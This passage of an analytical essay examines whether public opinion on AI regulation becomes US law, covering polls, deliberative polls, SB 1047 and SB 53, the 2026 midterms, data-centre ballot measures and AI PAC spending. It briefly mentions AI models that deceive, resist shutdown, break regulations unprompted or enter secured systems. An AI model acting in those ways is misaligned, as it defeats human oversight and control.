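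In a 25-country survey that Pew published in 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with a median of 34% across the countries surveyed. But many people elsewhere also want rules. In a study of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, published the same year by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 70% said AI needs regulation. In a nationally representative German survey from 2023, analysed in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought existing policy was adequate.

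### How the question changes the answer

People can tell an interviewer they want more regulation without giving anything up. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks how far people agree that "AI requires regulation" and mentions no drawback, but a question on international cooperation in the same questionnaire adds the words "even if this reduces [country]'s national sovereignty". Most polls on AI mention no drawback, so they show which way people lean but very little about how much they would give up.

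Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) gave people a forced choice between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Of the respondents, 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal. That is a clear majority for strict regulation, though a smaller one than some other polls suggest. In a Fox News poll from May 2026, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but the two polls didn't survey quite the same groups.

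Polls that involve China vary the most. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a choice between caution and getting ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, asked about American leadership by itself.

| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
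| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is for the US to lead the world in AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Pace, stopping AI and competition, in separate questions | Most would slow AI, very few would stop it, and most say the US must develop it faster than China |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | How important various government priorities are | About 8 in 10 call human control extremely or very important, and slightly under half say so of competing with China |

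A campaigner for a pause could accurately quote the Fox result, and an AI company could accurately quote the one from CBS. Fox asked respondents to choose between care and staying ahead, while CBS let them choose both, and they did. They may have in mind a slowdown in which China slows down too, or they may not have compared their two answers, as a legislature would have to.

Advocacy groups design their polls differently from neutral pollsters. In the survey that the Future of Life Institute published, nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. But respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support more than one. Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have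 supported both. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) circulates a memo of favourable polls, including a 2023 poll by YouGov and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, another advocacy group, in which 72% wanted to slow AI down. That is close to what neutral polls found, so the groups probably haven't invented the public's caution, but their figures on drastic measures deserve more suspicion than their figures on slowing AI down.

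The kind of AI in the question also matters. Very few people in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI completely, while 30% in the Bryson Gillette survey said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Those answers are compatible, because someone can like a chatbot and oppose superintelligence. A question that mentions only "AI" can't separate those two opinions.

### Whether people who know more want something else

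The survey the Future of Life Institute published is the most relevant here because it compares people by how well they did on the 16 abilities.

| | High scorers | Middle | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would never develop superhuman AI, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Would develop it through normal business or as fast as possible | 13% | 15% | 23% |
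| Call possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Call curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

(A parallel set of figures for AI that merely matches human experts adds up to 109% for the high scorers, so it must contain an error.)

People who knew more about AI wanted more caution and also saw more of the benefits. Hibbard would hope for this result, but it may not mean that learning about AI makes people more cautious. Of the high scorers, 47% were 55 or older and 53% had been to college, whereas the low scorers were younger and mostly hadn't, so the difference in their views may come from age and education rather than knowledge of AI. The quiz also gave points for believing that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown, which are reasons to fear it, so the score partly measures the attitude it is supposed to explain.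 Low scorers also agreed less with nearly every argument on either side, which could just mean that they cared less about the subject.

Worse, the result reverses when people rate their own knowledge. In the same survey, 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of daily users. Annenberg's summer wave found a smaller difference in the same direction, with 63% of heavy users saying government had done too little, compared with 70% of light users and 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Sampling error could explain a gap that size, though the spring wave had a similar gap between heavy and light users.

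Heavy users of AI were three times as likely as non-users to expect it to have a positive effect on the country (29% against 9%). Using AI a lot might have taught them that it is less dangerous than they had thought. It might also be that people who like AI use it more and people who distrust it stay away, or that some people use it because their job depends on it. Each of these explanations would produce the same gap, but education would make people less inclined to regulate AI only if the first is right.

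Eom and colleagues found that 48% of college graduates saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, the same share as among people with a high school education or less. Graduates were more likely to see large benefits, 28% against 21%. They might therefore accept more risk for the sake of the benefits, or ask for rules that account for both.

AI experts, arguably the best-informed people, tend to be less worried about AI than voters are. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups' views on 18 risks, from misinformation to the collapse of civilization. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than experts did, and wanted slower development. If knowledge explains that difference, teaching the public about AI might make it less cautious. But the difference could also arise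 because people who expect AI to go badly avoid the profession, because those who join it come to share their colleagues' hopes, or because many experts earn their living from AI. The experts were also judging the models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

### What happens when researchers supply the information

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. If chance decides who reads about AI's dangers, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics and everything else. A difference in their later answers must then come from either the reading or luck, and luck is an unlikely explanation in a large sample.

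In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three such experiments, with 10,800 participants in all. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, others read about harm it is already doing, and others read about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but not less about immediate harms, which stayed the larger worry in every case. This counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems like bias and job losses.

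*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses briefing packets, which are longer than headlines, and asks participants the same questions before and after reading. It mainly tests whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views. The researchers added a packet they call "Doomsday", made up of articles on severe, large-scale risks, to test whether one reading session can produce a measurable shift. This is a sensible check on the method, but it would be a bad model of public education because a packet of nothing but warnings tests how well warnings persuade. To find out what an informed public would want, researchers would have to give people the best case on both sides, let them ask questions, and check their views again months later.

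People with settled views seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read articles and excerpts on AI safety. Their concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a similar result from a less controlled setting, a March 2026 talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Among 89 people who attended, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Of the attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none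 raised it.

The newcomers may offer some support for Hibbard's view, since one evening was enough to change their minds. But a talk by an optimist could change their minds back. People who go to a talk with that title also aren't typical of the public, and without a control group nobody can say how much the event itself affected their views. The share who called the risk a global priority rose only from 93% before the event to 96% afterwards.

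### Citizens who study AI together

A mini-public comes closer to the kind of learning Hibbard needs. The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, is the version best suited to measuring change. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organizers poll a random, representative sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, then poll them again. Across many subjects, participants often learned a measurable amount and changed their minds substantially. They also moved closer together on some polarized issues, provided the issue was a complex policy and not mainly a matter of identity. Kahan's finding that knowledge can divide people may therefore depend on how they get it, because people discussing an issue with strangers have to answer views they could ignore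 when reading alone.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll that applied the method to AI. It included 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups to show how much opinion would have changed without the deliberation. The participants considered the proposals in a Colorado law on AI in consumer decisions. Because the law is real and has opponents, the exercise is more useful than a discussion of AI in general. But the law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not generative AI, so the participants' conclusions offer little evidence about limits on frontier models. The Colorado group is also too small to detect much besides a large majority, since a random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

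The next month, a citizens' assembly met in French-speaking Switzerland. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 40 citizens produced 20 proposals, and the organizers also surveyed 734 residents. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, who rate a list of proposals, assembly members write their own. This gives them more freedom but makes the effect of learning harder to measure, because organizers can't ask for members' views on a proposal before it exists.

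Governments have so far made modest use of citizens' assemblies on AI. In 2024 Belgium, while holding the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, convened about 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends on AI. They gave the government their recommendations in April, too late to influence the EU's main law on AI, which the European Parliament had approved a month earlier. Two universities ran the Swiss assembly, and a government doesn't have to respond to an assembly it didn't commission. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a proposal for a permanent national assembly on AI in Britain.

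Ireland has acted on recommendations from citizens' assemblies before. One with 99 members recommended ending the constitutional ban on most abortions, and voters ended it in 2018. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee asked in June for an assembly on AI. If it meets, and parliament or the voters act on its recommendations, that would be the first good test of whether an informed group can change a country's policy on AI. The comparison with abortion is limited, though, because Ireland could decide that question alone.

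### Who writes the briefing

One objection to this research is that somebody has to choose what participants read, and material that one group finds balanced will strike another as propaganda. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a University of Maryland project that explains issues to people before asking for their views, told respondents that some AI programs had "violated regulations, though they were not instructed to do so". That is true, but it also makes regulation sound like a good idea. The organizers could influence the result just by choosing which facts to include.

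The usual reply to concerns about bias is that opponents can check each other. Deliberative polls use materials that people on different sides have reviewed, and participants hear rival experts and can ask about anything the materials left out. Outside these polls, people learn about AI from news stories, advertisements and films, which nobody vets for balance.

Giving citizens a balanced briefing mostly works when the sides agree on what the dispute is about, and with AI they don't quite agree. Suppose a few respected scientists think superintelligence could kill everyone and others think the idea is silly. The second group would say that spending half of a two-day meeting on it overstates the danger, and the first would say that ten minutes is absurdly little, so no amount of time is neutral. It would be better to run the meeting twice with separate organizers, one chosen by people who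 want AI to go faster and one by people who want it to stop. If both groups of citizens reached similar conclusions, the briefing couldn't have mattered much, and if they didn't, the difference would show how much it mattered.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes a related complaint about the agenda, that deliberative polls let people choose only among options fixed in advance. Participants in the Stanford poll could judge the proposals in Colorado's law, but not whether anyone should build superintelligence. A citizens' assembly that writes its own proposals avoids part of this problem, although its organizers still choose the subject. The paper also notes that a deliberative poll shows what the public *would* think after learning more, not what it thinks now. A legislator who follows the poll against the wishes of actual voters may lose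 the next election.

### An informed public might choose speed

Informed people might want AI sooner, rather than wanting regulation as Hibbard expected. Annenberg found that 57% expected AI to help medical research and only 16% expected harm, the only favorable result among 13 areas. A parent who learned that a new model had a real chance of finding a treatment for their sick child might reasonably accept a lot of risk. The high scorers in the Bryson Gillette survey were the most cautious about superhuman AI, but they were also the most likely to call curing diseases a good reason for building AI as capable as human experts. A public with these views might vote to speed up medical AI and hold back everything that looks like superintelligence, if it is possible to do one without the other.

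Learning more about AI might also reassure people about jobs. According to The Next Web (2026), 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. The experts could be right, but they could also be thinking of their own jobs rather than most people's.

In Pew's June survey, 50% of people with a bachelor's degree said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 39% of people without one, though age and party made bigger differences. Thirty-six percent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Chatbot users were just as likely as other people to say China was ahead. The top-ranked AI companies are American at the time of writing, so the belief that China is ahead looks like a factual mistake that education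 could fix.

It is hard to predict how people's views on limiting AI would change if they learned that their country was ahead. Some might decide that it can afford to slow down and test its models. Others might want to protect a lead they hadn't known about. Nobody seems to have tested this by telling a random half of a sample who is ahead and then asking everyone about limits.

What people want after learning more would depend heavily on whether they came to believe that superintelligence can be controlled. If whoever builds it first will control it, losing the race would be terrible, and an informed voter could sensibly want their country to move faster, even at some risk. If nobody can control it, building it first brings no advantage, and the same voter should want a treaty with China instead. Experts disagree about which of these is right, and a well-run public education course would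 have to cover that disagreement.

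## Whether public opinion on AI becomes law

About two thirds of Americans say government has done too little to regulate AI, but by December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models. Hibbard's third premise is that the public's wishes become law even against opposition. It rests on his claim that the popular will decides policy on issues the public cares about, while lobbies usually decide the rest. Political scientists have tested both parts of that claim.

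### How often majorities get their way

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known test in 2014. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 on whether Americans favoured a specific change in national policy. For each change, they estimated its support among people on a middle income and among people richer than 90% of the population. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against it, and whether the government made the change within four years. Then they fitted an equation of the form

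chance of adoption = *a* + *b*₁ × (support on a middle income) + *b*₂ × (support among the affluent) + *b*₃ × (balance of interest groups),

in which each measure runs from 0 to 1. With only the first measure in the equation, its coefficient was 0.64, so policy seemed to follow the average citizen. With all three in, that coefficient fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the affluent got 0.76 and the interest groups 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens mostly get what they want when the affluent happen to want it too.

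Critics replied that affluent and middle-income people usually want the same thing. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the same questions and found a majority of both groups on the same side about 90% of the time. On the 185 questions where the majorities differed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. This count treats narrow disagreements the same as wide ones. But when two groups' opinions move together this closely, there are few cases from which to estimate their separate effects, and the original equation explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. The data are decent evidence that the affluent have more influence than other people, but weak evidence that other people have none.

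They also found, more troublingly for Hibbard, that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened within four years only about 43% of the time. Opponents can stop a bill at any of many stages in American government, so people who want a new law on AI need to win at every one.

### Why it matters how much voters care

In 2012 Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 state policies with estimates of majority opinion in each state. Policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on issues that got more attention. This supports Hibbard's point about lobbies, and it is why salience, the weight voters give an issue when choosing a candidate, matters as much as opinion.

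Suppose 70% of a district's voters want an AI law, and one in a hundred of them would vote against their representative for blocking it. She risks losing 0.7% of the vote, and may reasonably be more afraid of a company that threatens to pay for her opponent's advertisements. If one in ten would switch, she risks losing 7%, which is enough to lose many close races. A poll asking whether people want the law would show 70% support in both cases.

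Public attention also influences which part of an issue legislators address. Hibbard's argument depends on voters caring about how developers design AI. If voters care about AI for another reason, a legislature can satisfy them without regulating its design.

### California, Congress and the states

The first big American fight over frontier models was in California in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it,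 objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was.

It is hard to say whether Governor Newsom defied the public by vetoing SB 1047. In a poll for the bill's supporters, 77% of Californian voters favored requiring companies to test AI models for safety. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, whose questions described the bill much more negatively, found 28% support. Few voters had heard of the bill, so the governor had little to fear from them whether he signed or vetoed it.

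A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It left out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and new liability for catastrophes, and Anthropic endorsed it. The two bills seem to show partly that persistence works and partly that a bill passes once it has been cut down to what companies will accept. SB 53 binds developers who would have preferred no law, but it gives nobody the power to stop a project.

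Congress nearly blocked most state AI laws in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing them for ten years. This would have been an extreme form of preemption (national law overriding state law), because there was no national law to replace the state ones. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the Senate's opposition, since a compromise had collapsed shortly before the vote and even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it. Polls showed that the public disliked the moratorium, but it also faced organized opponents with their own reasons to resist it, including state attorneys general, Republican governors and children's safety groups.

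Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so states kept legislating. New York finalized its own law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, in 2026, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it while asking for a federal law. A developer might support such a law because it thinks the law is good, because it prefers two similar state laws to several different ones, or because it hopes a mild law will make a strict one less likely.

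The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reports that state legislators introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills in the last two sessions, and objects that a California or New York law could in practice regulate the whole country. That is a fair democratic complaint, since Texans can't vote for California's legislators. It would be a stronger argument for preempting state laws if Congress had its own AI law to replace them.

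### The elections of November 3, 2026

None of these fights had much to do with what voters cared about, but the midterm elections did, because many candidates had by then campaigned on AI or data centres. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the share at over half, but adds that AI and data centres were not the most crucial issue. The two figures aren't independent evidence, because the research firm SSRS ran the exit polls for a group of outlets that included the major networks, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. More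 voters cited corruption and the cost of living, about nine in ten for each (CBS News, 2026).

AI looks even less important in other polls. The table below includes two that the Cato Institute cites and one from Reason, a libertarian magazine.

| Poll | What voters judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exit poll, November 2026 | Whether an issue was a crucial or major factor in their vote | Corruption and living costs about 90% each, AI and data centres 56% |
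| NBC, October 2026 (Reason) | The most important issue facing the country | 3% said AI data centres |
| New York Times/Siena, October 2026 (Cato Institute) | The most important issue in their vote for Congress | Under 1% said AI and data centres |
| Gallup, 2026 (Cato Institute) | The importance of 11 issues | AI and data centres came 10th |

These results are compatible. The exit poll let people name as many factors as they liked, and the average voter named more than two of the three in the table. A question about the single most important issue records only their first choice. A voter who is angry about her electricity bill might call both living costs and data centres major factors, then choose living costs when she can pick only one. Neither question measures salience exactly. To measure it, a pollster would have to find out how many people would have voted differently if the candidates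 had swapped positions on AI.

Reports also differ on how many voters expect AI to do harm. NDTV Profit reports from NBC's exit poll that two thirds of voters nationally said AI will harm society more than it helps. The Cato Institute gives 58% for Ohio, 56% for Texas and 55% for Mississippi, and CBS says only "most voters". Geography could explain part of the gap, since all three states are more Republican than the country as a whole. The outlets may also treat voters who gave no answer differently. If 58% say harm, 30% say help and 12% don't answer, then 66% of those who did answer expect harm. The networks also kept updating their results as officials counted votes. All the reports show that a majority expected harm, but the exact size of that majority is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

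### The votes on data centres

Voters in ten states also decided directly on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 41 local contests, and voters favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of certain developments. Five of the measures were full bans and twelve were partial bans.

Other counts differ, mostly because people made them at different times or counted different things, but none suggests that the industry did well. The Free Press Journal cites a tracker that had 33 restrictive measures passing or leading late on election night, with about a dozen still uncounted. Reason reported two wins for the industry the next day. NDTV Profit says 43 cities voted for restrictions. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia count for the whole of 2026, in which 46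 of 47 decided measures went against data centres. Trackers may also differ in what they count as a data-centre measure, since some ballots in Ohio asked voters to recall officials who had supported a project.

Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that 80% of voters in Trenton approved a ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and that 87% in Perry approved restrictions. These majorities are large, but they come from places where residents cared enough to put the question on the ballot. A better sign of wider opinion is the CBS finding that most voters in cities, suburbs and the countryside alike opposed a data centre in their community.

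The measures are also narrower than many headlines made them seem. No state banned data centres. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), several measures apply only to data centres above 25 megawatts or last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. WVXU expects Ohio's permitted projects to go ahead largely as planned. But some measures will last. In Kansas, voters approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

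### What the money bought

Two networks of political committees spent heavily in these elections to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, whose largest backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First, which gets much of its backing from people at Anthropic, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit reported these results before two of Leading the Future's races had been called.

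| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

(The sums add up to $117 million, but Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that found $79 million of AI money across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future also spent on a race for governor, and both networks have other costs, which may explain some of the difference.)

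At first sight Leading the Future did much better. But many of its candidates were in safe seats, and a group can get a high win rate by choosing people who would have won anyway. Suppose that 40 of the 48 each had a 97% chance without its help, and the other eight had a 25% chance. The group should then expect

40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.25 = 40.8 wins,

almost exactly what it got, even if its money never changed a vote. Public First's lower rate could likewise mean that its money did nothing or that it chose harder races and won a few it would otherwise have lost. To find out what the money did, one would need to know how the same candidates would have done without it.

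Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The networks had good reasons to spend earlier. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising persuade almost nobody in general elections, where voters can just follow their party. Voters can't do that in a primary, so money should matter more there.

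The biggest fight was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June. Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act as a state legislator, lost even though Public First spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. His defeat looks like only a partial success for the side that wants lighter rules. It might frighten other legislators, but Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The race also lost Leading the Future a donation, as Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million after employees at OpenAI protested.

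The network spent over $4 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham's campaign for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In Florida the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor and then supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose.

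Companies may donate to gain access to politicians rather than to get them elected. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings and tell about a third of them, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors. Those offices made a senior official available three to four times as often. Such access is useful mainly for quietly weakening or stopping a bill, and a donor can get it as easily from a member in a safe seat as from one in a close race. Win rates don't measure this influence, or how many legislators keep silent because they saw what happened to Bores.

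In the 2026 election, AI money backed both sides of the debate over AI rules, whereas Hibbard had pictured the public on one side and the industry's lobbyists on the other. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, according to Sledge, and Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit connected with it, on condition that none of that money went to elections. Voters who want strict rules may welcome the help, but candidates who depend on one developer's money will find it harder to pass a law that the developer dislikes. Because the industry was divided, the election can't show whether the public would beat a united one.

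### What the voters constrained

The local votes are fully democratic constraints, but they apply to data centres, and most people who voted for them seem to have been thinking about the buildings. In WVXU's interviews, Ohioans talked about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reports their August survey of 1,000 adults, which asked opponents of data centres to explain their views in their own words. The environment was mentioned by 28%, quality of life by 15% and the cost of utilities by 10%. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

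Restrictions in a few dozen towns can't leave developers short of computing power when Ohio alone has more than 200 projects planned or under construction and, as the Cato Institute notes, Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. The restrictions may even help companies that already have the computing power they need, because existing data centres will face less competition and, according to National Law Review, may be able to charge higher rents. Statewide limits would be more serious, and a group called Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment banning large data centres in the state.

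Even a real shortage of computing power would be a crude way to make AI safer, because it would delay dangerous and harmless models equally and give inspectors no right to examine either kind. Hibbard wanted a rule about what the machines are for, and towns could not set such a rule through zoning.

The anger about data centres might still lead to rules on AI models through the politicians it helped elect. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes William Lawrence, a new congressman from Michigan, who built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. If many members are like him, voters worried about data centres' water use will have elected a Congress with many members who worry about superintelligence. That would be lucky for Hibbard, though voters wouldn't have reached this result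 in the way he described.

### Whether the vote was a mandate on AI

Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI. An investment strategist quoted by The Free Press Journal said the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump. Democrats who had run partly on a moratorium on data centres won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, which their party hadn't held for decades. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

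CBS News (2026) calls the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". In its exit poll, most voters said that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran was the wrong decision. *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that in the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, about four in ten said they had voted to express opposition to Trump, and most named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. If voters had mainly wanted limits on AI, one would expect them to have trusted the winners more on the issue.

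Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It argues that the issue still mattered, and suggests that so many Republicans had turned against data centres that attacking them no longer set a Democrat apart. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more likely to run such advertisements. The link in the August survey has a similar weakness. Trump praised data centres loudly, so some people may have turned against them because they already disliked him.

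The evidence better supports the view that the vote was mostly about other things, since prices and Trump come first in nearly every poll. But a mandate in the strict sense is rare for any issue. Politicians act on what they think voters will punish next time, and NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective saying that members will now be more afraid of voters than of pro-AI money. He has an interest in saying so, but a politician who reads that 56% of voters called AI a major factor can't be sure it is safe to ignore them.

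### What stands between the vote and a law

A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block it. The new Democratic majority has 56 members, so it would need four Republicans, assuming all the Democrats agree. The president can then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. A spokesman for Leading the Future mentioned the 60-vote requirement after the election and told advocates of regulation to build a broad coalition.

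Trump has not ruled out signing AI legislation. In March his administration asked Congress to protect children, prevent AI from raising electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans on using the technology. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to bring their proposals closer to that list. They could probably pass something that way, and much of it would please voters worried about household bills. None of the five items is a limit on how developers build frontier models.

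The first bill to move after the election was a bipartisan one on affordability and jobs, which the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance on November 9. According to Crowell & Moring, it changes the rules for federal permits and directs the energy regulator to protect households from the costs of supplying data centres. Seventy-three votes would be enough to overcome a filibuster and to meet the Senate's threshold for overriding a veto. Congress can evidently act on AI when voters see its costs in their energy bills.

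Democrats also disagree about who should write a law on the models themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, hasn't ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept his post as leader on December 1 against Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't taken a position. A bill that three committees claim can wait a long time for a vote, and voters in both parties are unlikely to notice why.

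The main proposals would give the public's representatives very different amounts of power. Crowell & Moring describe these five. The sponsor of the fourth had not yet introduced it as of mid-November.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who could stop a system |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Report incidents, accept independent audits and keep assessing safety | The commerce secretary, if there is an imminent risk of catastrophe |
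| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the technical ability to shut their systems down | The homeland security secretary, when a system causes certain catastrophes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Release no superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | The act would impose the pause directly |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Build no model that can improve itself until safeguards are in place | The act would prohibit such models directly, with criminal penalties for some violations |
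| AI Agent Accountability Act | Answer for hacking by their AI agents | Nobody, though victims could sue |

Wording could decide whether some of these proposals would work. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence by criteria such as the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Today's models already do the first and have done the second. If a model had to meet only some of the criteria, the act might cover products that companies already sell, but if it had to meet all of them, perhaps no system would count until it was too late to shut it down. A ban on releasing such a system also wouldn't stop a company from using one internally, so the temporary pause on development matters most for preventing that.

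The FRONTIER Act is arguably the closest to a compromise. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Its emergency order would apply even to a model that a company uses only internally, so the government could use it to stop a project. But Lori Trahan, a Democrat who helped write the bill, is now reworking it to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Overriding state laws is a large part of what many Republicans and developers want from a federal law. If Democrats refuse to do so, they may not find four Republican senators to support the bill, but accepting a broad override could displace stricter rules in California and New York.

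State governments could change that bargain. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more states. If those states pass different AI laws, developers will have more reason to want a single federal standard, even a fairly strict one. Waiting may therefore lead to better terms, but AI models will become more capable in the meantime.

Bills that Congress hasn't passed expire when the session ends in early January, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. Even if the FRONTIER Act then passed unchanged and Trump signed it, his commerce secretary would decide whether a danger was grave enough to halt a frontier model. Voters who disagree with the secretary's judgment could replace the president in 2028.

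## Whether lawmaking can keep up with AI

If Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act in 2027, the law will govern models built after its sponsors drafted it. Hibbard's fourth premise is that the law comes in time. Scholars of technology gave reasons to doubt this long before chatbots existed.

### Too early, then too late

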